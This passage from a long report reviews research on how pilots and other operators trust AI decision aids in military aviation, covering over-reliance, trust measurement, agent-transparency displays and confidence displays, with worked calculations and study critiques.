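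The order of judgment and advice probably matters too. In the aircraft tests, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, and the screen displayed their answer as a reminder, so switching to the AI's answer meant admitting a mistake. Skitka's students, who followed 65% of wrong recommendations, saw each one before they responded and were also busy tracking a target. The tests differ in too many other ways to say how much of the gap between 65% and 8% comes from the order. But if a fighter's display shows a contact and its label together, the pilot can't form a view first, and would probably follow wrong advice more often than the cadets' 8%.

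### How often the advice is wrong

In both aircraft tests, the AI was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Ignoring its advice, which looked like algorithm aversion, was therefore the best policy in the experiment, although participants could not have known that.

A short calculation shows when it pays to follow an adviser. Suppose a person is right with probability a, the AI is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, one of them must be right, and

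chance that the person is right = a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)).

If a cadet who is right 77% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right half the time, the cadet has a 77% chance of being right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that chance falls to 15%. Keeping the original answer is therefore sensible with the first AI but usually a mistake with the second. For a member of the public who is right 52% of the time, switching to the first AI's answer lowers the chance of being right only slightly, to 48%.

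The formula assumes that the person has no extra information about the particular contact. A pilot who has just seen a friendly Link 16 symbol on top of it is much more likely to be right than they are on average. The formula also fails if the pilot and the AI share a source of error, such as a missing IFF reply.

### The same pilots can make both errors

Suppose an AI labels 1,000 contacts "hostile", and a group of pilots follows 40% of the wrong labels and rejects 20% of the right ones, however accurate the AI is. These numbers are invented for illustration.

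| Share of labels that are right | Wrong labels followed | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| 99% | 4 of 10 | 198 of 990 |

The pilots follow 40% of the AI's wrong labels and reject 20% of its right ones, however accurate it is. With the least accurate AI, they make twice as many errors by following wrong labels as by rejecting right ones, so an experimenter who only counted errors would report over-reliance. With the most accurate AI, nearly all their errors are rejections, so the experimenter would report aversion. A fair comparison between experiments therefore has to use the two percentages rather than the error counts.

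The totals also count both kinds of error equally. When 90% of the labels are right, the sceptical pilots make 220 errors, of which 40 are shots at friendly or neutral aircraft and 180 are missed opportunities to fire at an enemy. Pilots who accepted every label would make only 100 errors, but all of them would be shots at friendly or neutral aircraft. If one such shot is as bad as five missed opportunities, the sceptical pilots do better, with a weighted total of 380 against 500.

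An average may also combine two kinds of pilot. The same percentages would result if 40% of the pilots accepted every label, while the other 60% caught every wrong label but rejected a third of the right ones. Telling the whole squadron to be more sceptical would help the first group but make the second reject even more right labels. The instructor would need each pilot's results to decide what advice to give them.

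### Battle managers and fighter pilots

The US Air Force's DASH experiments in 2025 came closer to air combat. Software proposed courses of action to air battle managers, who direct fighters from the ground or from an early-warning aircraft. These proposals are harder to check than target identifications because there may be no single right answer, and a poor plan can be consistent with every instrument reading. Measuring only how quickly the software produces plans and how many are workable would not show whether battle managers over-rely on it.

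None of the participants in the three main experiments was flying or under fire. People in the aircraft tests had only seconds to identify each picture, while a pilot might have half a minute or a minute. But unlike a pilot, they could give the task their full attention.

The aircraft tests also did not measure omission errors. Participants had to judge every picture before receiving advice, so the AI could not cause them to overlook an aircraft by failing to mention it. A pilot whose display marks one of 12 contacts as a threat may never examine the other 11, and the cadets' good results do not show how often that would happen.

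## Measuring pilots' trust in simulators and in flight

The West Point cadets and the members of the public who took the aircraft test reported nearly equal trust in AI, but the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. A squadron's trust survey could miss a difference in behavior that large. Researchers have therefore tried to measure trust while people work, by asking for ratings during a mission, recording how they respond to advice, tracking their eyes and monitoring their heart activity.

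### Ratings, behaviour, gaze and heart rate

Questionnaires are the most common measure of trust, and people usually fill them in after the task. Different questionnaires can give quite different scores for the same aid. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 adults took a picture-memory test with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After the last of 40 trials, they rated their trust on a slider from 0 to 100 and then completed two standard questionnaires.

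| Aid's reliability | Slider | Jian questionnaire | Muir and Moray questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| 80% | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| 90% | 82 | 65 | 72 |

All three scores rise with reliability, so any of them can help distinguish a better aid from a worse one. But the slider scores suggest that people trusted the 80% aid about as much as it deserved, while the questionnaire scores suggest that they distrusted it. Neither conclusion is well supported, because a trust score of 74 does not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 74% of the time.

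A questionnaire after landing also gives only one answer for the whole mission. To track how trust changes during a task, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues developed a score from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust) that people update with a keystroke as they work (*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, 2023). They tested it on 28 people who used simulated drones to find tornado survivors while software recommended flight paths. Participants often ignored the on-screen prompt to update their score until a researcher reminded them, and a pilot in combat would have even less attention to spare.

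Hartzler and colleagues also recorded how participants handled each set of recommendations. They treated accepting a set unread as a sign of high trust, checking it first as a sign of moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. Participants checked 81% of the 841 sets, rejected 96 unread and accepted 23 unread. Unread acceptance was more common when participants had just reported high trust, but the overall link between ratings and behaviour was modest. The researchers thought participants checked so much because they had time to. Behaviour is a good measure of reliance, but it is an uncertain measure of trust because a hurried pilot may rely on advice without trusting it.

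Eye tracking requires no input from the pilot. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, analysed eye movements from 22 of the same participants and found that their gaze was more scattered when they reported low trust. They then trained models to detect low trust from gaze. The best model was right 76% of the time, identified every case of low trust, and was correct in 76% of the cases it labelled low. These figures are consistent only if the model labelled essentially every case as low trust, so the result is not evidence that software can detect trust from gaze. Models trained on some people also performed poorly on others.

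Heart rate and similar signals respond to effort, fear and hard turns as well as to trust. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a 2026 review, reports that real flights cause larger changes in heart-rate variability and more anxiety than matched simulator scenarios. A device calibrated to a pilot's normal readings in a simulator could therefore register the strain of real flying as a change in trust.

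### Comparing trust with reliability

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was calibrated. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides on software that flies dogfights, uses definitions based on three probabilities:

- P(auto), the chance that the aid succeeds at the task
- P(trust), the pilot's estimate of that chance
- P(man), the chance that the pilot would succeed without the aid

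A pilot over-trusts the aid when P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto), and under-trusts it when P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto).

Suppose two pilots each identify 80% of contacts correctly without help. One believes the AI is right 90% of the time, and the other believes it is right 70% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, the first pilot relies on it sensibly and the second under-trusts it. If the enemy then switches to unfamiliar radar settings and the AI's accuracy falls to 60% while both pilots' ratings of it stay the same, the first pilot over-trusts it and the second is right to prefer their own judgment.

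*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that tracks a person's trust in a machine alongside the machine's trustworthiness. One participant, a non-expert doing a legal task, began with a trust score of 0.66 when the machine's trustworthiness score was 0.93. The machine's score then dropped to about 0.73, but the participant's trust stayed the same. At the next step, the participant's trust rose to 0.88 although the machine had not improved, so the participant was now over-trusting it. Across the 144 steps the researchers logged, people barely reacted when the machine got worse.

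Researchers have not settled how to make this comparison over repeated use, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). In air combat, P(auto) is probably the harder part to measure, because an AI's accuracy depends on which signals the enemy is sending at that moment.

### Live dogfights with an agent at the controls

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) measured pilots' trust during flight. Nine evaluation pilots flew in nine live scenarios in which an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight within visual range. The pilots managed the wider mission while monitoring the agent. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload and performance on the mission task.

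They proposed three signs of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how the pilot divided attention between checking it and other work, and how high the pilot's workload was. They checked these signs against the pilots' own ratings, but left it to future work to classify the measured trust as appropriate trust, over-trust or under-trust. This classification matters because each sign has more than one explanation. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may be complacent, or may have learned that it flies well. Workload may also rise because the opponent has got behind the aircraft. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examined how much the distance between the two aircraft and their relative position affect workload.

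A follow-up study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), tested a system designed to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent and their other tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the experimenters simulated the agents' control of it. With the system on, pilots did better at their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

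The better performance and lower workload are clear benefits. The rise in trust is harder to judge. The system directs pilots' attention but doesn't make the agent fly any better, so more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. To find out, experimenters would need to make the agent fly badly in some runs and see whether pilots using the system noticed sooner.

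Researchers could measure pilots' trust during flights of the X-62A, an experimental F-16. In August 2026, the US Air Force announced that AI had flown the aircraft in 27 intercepts. These took place in April against a T-38 jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). In an earlier series of tests, a crew of two took off manually and then started the agent from a tablet, Aerospace America reports. Such a crew could wear eye trackers, and engineers could replay each intercept to judge whether the crew's trust in the agent was justified.

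Researchers would learn little about trust from counting how often pilots disengaged an agent that seldom failed. During the X-62A's 2023 dogfights against a crewed F-16, the safety pilots never had to take control, according to Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*. The count would therefore have been zero whether the pilots were complacent or attentive.

Researchers can also study trust using recordings made for other purposes. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests to trace how trust grew and declined. The flights were meant to develop the autonomy, so the crews were not performing for a trust experiment.

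### The running score in an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested the running score in a more realistic setting. Both work for CAE, the simulation company where Scielzo had helped develop the score. The participants were 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience. The pilots averaged about 1,600 flight hours, though some had flown Apache helicopters rather than fighters.

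Each participant sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four drones against enemy air defences. Each of four missions contained five radar contacts, some real and some decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each contact. Under the rules of engagement, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could open the individual drones' sensor data to check the score. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

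| Mission | First three recommendations | Last two recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions 2 and 3, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. It did not differ significantly between missions 2 and 3, although the advice was right five times in mission 2 and three times in mission 3. It did differ significantly between missions 1 and 3, although the advice was right twice in mission 1, only one time fewer than in mission 3. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust and that later changes in accuracy have little effect on it. Hartzler's participants had similarly rejected more good recommendations in missions that began with poor ones.

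The mission averages can't fully support that conclusion, because the mission 3 average includes ratings from before the fourth contact, when high trust was justified. Comparing ratings just before and after the advice changed would show whether participants were slow to react. If they were, an enemy would gain by saving deceptive signals for late in a fight.

The running score did not significantly predict how accurately participants identified contacts. Trust ratings from a questionnaire after each mission did, with a correlation of 0.41. But good advice raises both trust and accuracy, so this correlation doesn't show that trusting the software made anyone more accurate.

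The heart-rate results were even weaker. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, and the experimenters lost more data through mistakes. Heart rate changed when participants learned the outcome of a decision, but by less than a tenth of its normal variation, and surprise could explain the change as well as trust could.

### One unreliable drone among four

A pilot who sees one drone make a mistake may lose trust in all of them. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. Keller and Rice found it in a laboratory in 2009. Lyons, Mator and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, looked for it in 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired.

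In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, each pilot supervised four simulated drones through six scenarios. In four of them, one drone fell behind in formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end, the pilot rated each drone and picked one to strike an important ground target.

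PsyPost reports that the faulty drone did not significantly reduce trust in the other three. Pilots found the faulty drone more mentally demanding, and the drones they trusted more took less effort. The experimenters also gave some drones different names and capabilities to see whether this helped pilots distinguish them, but it made no clear difference.

This is encouraging, but 13 pilots are too few to rule out the effect. A simple comparison of two ratings from each pilot would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is large. The choice of strike drone is also an imprecise measure, because a pilot choosing at random would avoid the faulty drone in all four scenarios almost a third of the time.

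Whether a pilot should judge drones separately or as a group depends on what went wrong. If one drone lags because of a damaged engine, the pilot has no reason to doubt the others. But if one misidentifies an aircraft and all four drones in the formation run the same model, the others may make the same mistake.

### Four pilots and a route planner

In *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, Donnot, Hauret and colleagues at the French Air Warfare Center and the defence company Thales came closest to measuring calibration, because they compared what pilots did with whether the aid could help. In a Mirage 2000 simulator, four military pilots had to cross hostile territory and bomb a target on time while staying below 10,000 feet and away from enemy radar. An AI planner called PathOptim offered a green route that avoided missile sites as far as possible, a fast red route through the missiles' range,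 and an amber compromise.

Missile sites appeared and disappeared during the flight, and the pilot had to refresh the planner to get routes that took account of them. The researchers also added soldiers with rocket launchers, which the planner could not detect. They had told the pilots about its limitations. They classified each event by what the pilot did:

| Classification | What the pilot did |
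|---|---|
| Trust | Used the planner when it could help |
| Distrust | Neither refreshed it nor followed a route, although it could help |
| Defiance | Refreshed it but did not follow a route |
| Over-trust | Failed to refresh it when necessary, or refreshed it for a threat it could not detect |

The four pilots followed a proposed route for 62% to 73% of their flying time, and all of them bombed the target and survived. The share of events classified as trust ranged from 33% to 82% across pilots. The rest were over-trust or under-trust, even though the pilots knew the planner's limits. Pilots who used the planner more tended to show more trust.

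With only 6 to 13 events per pilot, a few decisions could account for much of that range. The classification also depends on an assumed reason for each action. A pilot who looked at the new routes and rejected them may have seen a better one, such as a valley, and a pilot who didn't refresh the planner may have been too busy. Donnot and colleagues replayed the missions with eye tracking and radio calls to look for such causes, a practical method for four pilots that would be slow with forty.

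### How trust changes after successes and errors

Yang and colleagues measured how participants' trust in an aid changed from one trial to the next. In each trial, participants chose the picture they remembered, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was right and then rated their trust. When the aid was right, trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 100, depending on how the participant had done. When it was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points, about three times as much.

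Someone who simply kept count of a mostly reliable aid's successes and errors would lose more trust after an error than they gained after a success, although people often take this pattern as a sign that they judge machines unfairly. Suppose an aid has been right 16 times out of 20 (80%). One more success raises its record to 17 out of 21, a gain of about 1 percentage point. An error lowers it to 16 out of 21, a loss of nearly 4. Errors from a mostly reliable aid carry more information because they are rarer.

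The clearer sign of bias was that the loss of trust after an error depended on the outcome. Among participants whose first answer was right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but by only 3.7 if it was right, even though the aid had made the same mistake. A fighter pilot who catches a wrong "hostile" label at the last moment may likewise treat it as a minor fault, although it is equally strong evidence that the model is unreliable as a label that led to a shootdown.

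Feedback may explain why Yang's participants reacted to errors while those in the *CRiDiT* tests hardly did. Yang's participants could tell after every trial whether the aid had been right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people who received immediate feedback learned within 50 trials to correct for an over- or underconfident AI. The researchers expected learning to be harder if feedback came late or never, as it may after a shot beyond visual range.

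### Small samples and simulated danger

The pilot studies are too small to show how common over-trust is. If one fighter pilot in five badly over-trusted an AI, a random sample of four would include no such pilot 41% of the time, a sample of nine 13%, and a sample of 13 about 5%. The studies' samples were also not random, since they included test pilots and retired pilots. Small studies can still reveal large changes within the same people, such as the fall in trust when Scielzo and Lin's software gave bad advice.

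Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, and a simulator removes most of that vulnerability. A pilot in a practice dogfight in a real aircraft can hit the ground or the other aircraft, but isn't under enemy fire. Fear in combat might make pilots check advice more carefully, or it might leave them less time and attention for checking, so its effect on the results is unclear.

None of the flight or drone studies asked pilots to decide whether another aircraft was friendly. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often pilots follow wrong "hostile" labels, researchers would need to observe responses to about 100 wrong labels, and more if many of the responses came from the same pilots. An AI that is right 95% of the time would have to produce about 2,000 labels to yield that many errors. Simulator experimenters can collect the responses much sooner by inserting wrong labels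 on purpose.

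## Displays that show what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects

The French pilots who flew with a route planner knew its general limits but still sometimes misjudged when it could help. A display might help at each decision by showing what the software intends, why, and what it expects to happen. Researchers call this agent transparency, an agent being software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. In several experiments, people who saw an agent's reasons caught more of its mistakes. But when the US Army tried a transparent display on its aviators, their workload rose and they understood the situation less well.

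### From awareness to display

Most of this work builds on Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. The theory has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) repeats Endsley's examples from air combat. A pilot perceives three enemy aircraft, understands their objectives from their spacing and location, and projects how likely they are to attack.

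*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) uses Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to decide what a display should show about an agent. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account, such as fuel or a no-fly zone. Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, including the chance of success and any uncertainty. In Endsley's theory, each level depends on the one before, but a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3.

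They did not expect transparency to increase trust in every agent, because a display that reveals an agent's unreliability should lower trust in that agent.

### An uncrewed wingman proposes to leave formation

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is patrolling beside a fighter, and its software proposes leaving formation to investigate a contact. The messages below are invented. The reading times assume three words or numbers per second, a rough guess for a pilot who is also flying.

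| Level | What the pilot reads | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: action | Proposal: leave formation, investigate contact bearing 040, 35 miles. | 3 seconds |
| 2: reasons | No IFF reply. No Link 16 match. Wingman closest. Fuel allows return. | 4 seconds |
| 3: outcome | Identification in 50 seconds. Back in four minutes. Left side uncovered meanwhile. | 4 seconds |
| 3: uncertainty | Return time uncertain if contact turns. | 2 seconds |

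The pilot needs 13 seconds to read everything, before checking or deciding anything. In the head-on engagement described earlier, the aircraft would close nearly 8 kilometres in that time. Reading would also take up between a fifth and almost half of the 30 to 60 seconds the pilot had to identify the contact.

With level 1 alone, the pilot can only take the proposal on trust. Level 3 shows that the fighter's left side will be unprotected for four minutes. Level 2 lets the pilot catch a mistake in the reasoning. For example, if the fighter's own Link 16 display has a friendly symbol beside the contact, the line "No Link 16 match" suggests that the wingman is missing data. Showing only levels 1 and 3 for urgent decisions would save four seconds, but it would remove that line and with it a good way to notice a wrong proposal.

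Pictures could reduce how much the pilot has to read. In Chen and colleagues' design for controlling several vehicles, a larger icon means a vehicle will arrive sooner and a fainter one means it suits the task less well. The display could similarly draw the wingman's planned path and shade the side the wingman would leave uncovered. The F-16's ground-collision system already uses converging marks that need no text.

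*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to two-way communication. The agent also estimates what the human is doing and who is responsible for which task, and the human can correct the agent's assumptions. For example, the wingman might hold back its proposal because it estimates that the pilot is busy guiding a missile, and display that estimate so the pilot can correct it. The pilot could also tell the wingman to ignore a constraint that no longer applies. The paper describes a simulated robot that showed soldiers its estimate of what their squad was doing, but leaves a test of full two-way communication to future work.

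### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on the model. College students directed uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea to defend a base. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intentions.

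Bhaskara reports results for the two fuller displays and how much adding the reasons improved on showing the plan alone. The first row, for the plan alone, is calculated from those figures.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the automation's reasons helped students both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones, while showing its uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting wrong ones. Students followed 19% of the wrong plans with the fullest display, compared with 45% when they saw only the plan. On average, they made about 6.9 correct choices over eight missions with the fullest display, compared with 5.4 with the plan alone. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload.

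However, the reasons on the display were always accurate. The agent's plans failed because of information it had not considered, so an accurate list of its reasons could help students see what was missing. An AI that mistakes one radar for another would give the pilot a false reason, and the experiment did not test whether people notice false reasons.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar base-defence task but separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty. According to the 2018 paper on the two-way model, participants again did best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to respond.

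### When an extra detail undid the benefit

The same 2018 paper describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One display gave only the recommendation, a second added a reason such as "dense fog", and a third also showed how old that information was, such as one hour. People who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. Adding the information's age cancelled most of that benefit and increased people's reported trust in the agent.

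The researchers suspected that participants did not know how to interpret the age, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared. A fighter display can't leave out the age of a Link 16 position, because a jet flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds. It could instead show what the age implies by drawing a circle with a 6-kilometre radius around a position that is 20 seconds old.

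In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes and so could check the recommendation themselves. The agent's reasons then helped little and seemed to harm the decisions of people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire.

In studies of the simulated squad robot, people understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its reasons, but adding its uncertainty brought no further improvement. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that in the last study of the series, transparency increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

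### Where the reviews agree and conflict

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021. They found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Only two experiments found a higher workload. In one study, participants flew with an automated wingman that dealt with surface-to-air missile threats, and their workload fell when it communicated how it meant to support them.

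Results for situation awareness were mixed, partly because researchers measured it differently. One study found an improvement when it tested what people knew about the situation, but none when it asked them to rate their own awareness.

Rajabiyazdi was more cautious in a 2023 University of Toronto thesis. A meta-analysis of ten studies did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because it could improve performance in some tasks and worsen it in others, which could produce the same uncertain average.

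Experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues also reviewed, suggest that the placement of information is one reason for the variation. When the display showed the automation's activity next to the component it was controlling, operators responded faster and reported less workload. When separate screens described what a plant-wide agent was doing, operators noticed fewer problems in the plant. In a cockpit, this would favour putting the reason for a contact's label beside its symbol instead of on another page.

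Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. Only four used people who did the job in question, and in two of those four the participants were ordinary car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people.

### Tests closer to the cockpit

Helldin's 2014 experiment was closer to combat identification. Participants classified targets with no support, with an automated system's proposed classification, or with the proposal and its reasoning. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) reports that in this experiment, more transparency improved performance but also increased decision time and workload. The display that included the reasoning held far more information than the others, and participants thought more training would have made them faster.

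In the most relevant recent test, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 qualified US Army aviators worked on four computer tasks at once. Software estimated each aviator's workload to determine when automation should take over part of the work. The display showed the automation's state and its reasons in some sessions and hid them in others. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose to hand over a task or the automation took it.

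The transparent display increased the aviators' workload (p = .002) and made them less efficient at managing multiple tasks. When the display hid the reasons, they were better at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen (p = .005). Transparency did not significantly increase trust. Letting the aviators choose the handover mattered more, because they then relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching it work.

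This result may be compatible with Mercado's. The students had to choose a plan, and the agent's reasons helped them do it. The aviators had four tasks of their own, and an explanation of why the automation was taking one over may have been little help with the other three. A fighter pilot considering the wingman's proposal resembles both groups, because the reasons matter to the decision but reading them takes attention from flying and watching other contacts.

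Professionals can use a transparent display when they have time to study it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two agents direct simulated traffic, with a display that marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. Controllers could see that one agent was too cautious because it treated a faster aircraft as a risk when it was gaining on a slower one at only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". But they were observing and commenting aloud, so the sessions don't show whether they could have noticed this while controlling traffic themselves.

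### Reading time, uncertainty and persuasive reasons

The time a pilot has may matter more than the amount of text. In 2017, Bhaskara noted that researchers did not yet know whether time pressure would weaken the benefits of transparency. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by time pressure. Just reading the wingman's full message would take about as long as the shorter limit.

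Chen's idea of showing only levels 1 and 3 in urgent situations remains largely untested. All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed added information to the display in steps, comparing less information with more.

Stated uncertainty can also slow decisions, because the pilot has to read it every time, even though it helps mainly when the agent is wrong. Suppose the wingman makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and pilots respond as Mercado's students did. Adding uncertainty to the reasons would cut the number of wrong proposals they follow from about 17 to about 10. If each statement took two seconds to read, pilots would spend 33 minutes reading to avoid about seven mistakes. That time is well spent on patrol if a mistake could lead to the loss of an aircraft, but two seconds can be too long when a firing window lasts only ten. A symbol may be quicker to read than a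 sentence.

A convincing rationale can also increase trust in a wrong plan. Mercado's students trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, although the agent was wrong just as often. The extra trust did no harm in that study, because the students also rejected more of the wrong plans. But with RoboLeader, people who trusted the advice more also accepted more wrong advice. The wingman's message could also make a wrong recommendation convincing, because one power failure aboard a friendly aircraft could cause both "No IFF reply" and "No Link 16 match". Hobbs and Li advise designers to balance explanations so that they neither distract the operator nor cause overtrust. With a learned model, it may also be unclear whether the displayed reason produced the recommendation.

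### Changing the display with the phase of flight

One reply to these objections is to vary the display during the flight. On patrol, the pilot could see all three levels and learn how the wingman reasons. During an engagement, the display would show only the proposed action and its main consequence, and the pilot could press a button to see the reasons. Vogl and colleagues similarly recommend hiding the reasons by default and showing them only in certain phases or on request.

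The experiment did not test a display that changes with the phase of the mission. The aviators' missions had no distinct phases, and each session used either the transparent or the opaque display throughout. The recommendation is a reasonable inference from the measured drawback, but the experiment can't show that a changing display would avoid that drawback or keep the benefits.

A display that changes between phases could also introduce mistakes. If the reasons disappear when an engagement begins, the pilot may not know whether they are hidden or unavailable, so the display would need to show which. The software also has to detect the change of phase, and a patrol can become an engagement within seconds. If the display switches late, the pilot gets the longest messages when there is least time to read them. Letting the pilot make the switch would avoid surprises, consistent with Vogl and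 colleagues' findings on voluntary handovers, but it would add a task at a busy moment.

Experimenters could test fighter pilots in a simulator with a full display, a short one and one that changes with the phase of the mission. They would need to insert wrong proposals both on patrol and during engagements, and make some of the displayed reasons false. They could then measure how many wrong proposals pilots accepted with each display, and how many good shots pilots missed while reading it.

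## Showing the AI's confidence and the alternatives it rejected

A display can also show how sure the AI is and what else the contact might be. Suppose a model gives a 48% chance that a contact is a hostile fighter, 41% that it is a friendly one and 11% that it is something else. If the display shows only the most likely answer, the pilot sees the same "hostile" symbol as if the chance were 99%. A pilot who saw the 41% chance that the contact was friendly would have reason to look for more evidence before firing. But the percentages help only if they are roughly right, and percentages that were right in testing can be wrong in a war that differs from the test conditions.

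### Anchoring on the first label

Anchoring is relying too heavily on one piece of information, usually the first. An anchored pilot may look at the other evidence but change their mind too little. For example, sensor readings alone might leave a pilot 30% sure that a contact is hostile. A pilot who sees a "hostile" label based on those same readings before reviewing them might end up 60% sure, even though the label added no information. Experimenters can test for anchoring by giving two groups the same label and evidence in opposite orders, since the order shouldn't affect the answer.

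A single symbol anchors the pilot on one identification and hides the competing possibility. It can even show a contact as hostile when it is more likely to be friendly. If a model assigns 40% to one hostile type and 30% to each of two friendly types, the most likely type is hostile, but the contact has a 60% chance of being friendly.

Early experience with a model may also anchor trust. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) measured how much participants trusted a simulated classifier's later work after they had checked 25 images it had labelled. People who had seen only high-confidence labels changed fewer of them and trusted the classifier more afterwards. That may not be a bias, because they had seen only its better work. Other participants saw the classifier's confidence rise or fall over the 25 images. This is a closer test of anchoring, but the researchers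 concluded only that the order may have anchored these participants' trust.

The researchers compared seven versions of the screen, including ones that showed the AI's confidence as a number, as bar charts or not at all, but the choice of images seemed to affect trust more. A squadron that first sees an AI demonstrated on easy contacts might therefore trust it too much, even if the display shows its confidence accurately.

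### Instructor pilots with an icing aid

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw its confidence change as they flew.

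The pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This reversal matters because wing and tail icing can require nearly opposite recoveries.

One overall reliability figure is less useful to a pilot than a confidence level that changes with the situation. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in half of all situations and 65% of the time in the other half. Its overall reliability is 80%, which understates its reliability in the first half and overstates it in the second. A pilot who sees the confidence change can accept the aid's advice in the first half and check it in the second.

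Some of the benefit may not carry over to air combat. The aircraft's behaviour showed the instructor pilots whether their response was working while they could still change it. A fighter pilot can reverse a wrong identification only before the missile hits, and usually has no such feedback by then. Falling confidence could still prompt the pilot to wait. Rising confidence is less trustworthy if it comes from repeated readings by one sensor, because a fault in that sensor would affect every reading.

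### Soldiers with identification aids

Researchers in Toronto, including Jamieson, Hollands, Neyedli and Wang, studied an aid that works much like IFF. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. As with IFF, a missing answer doesn't prove the target is an enemy.

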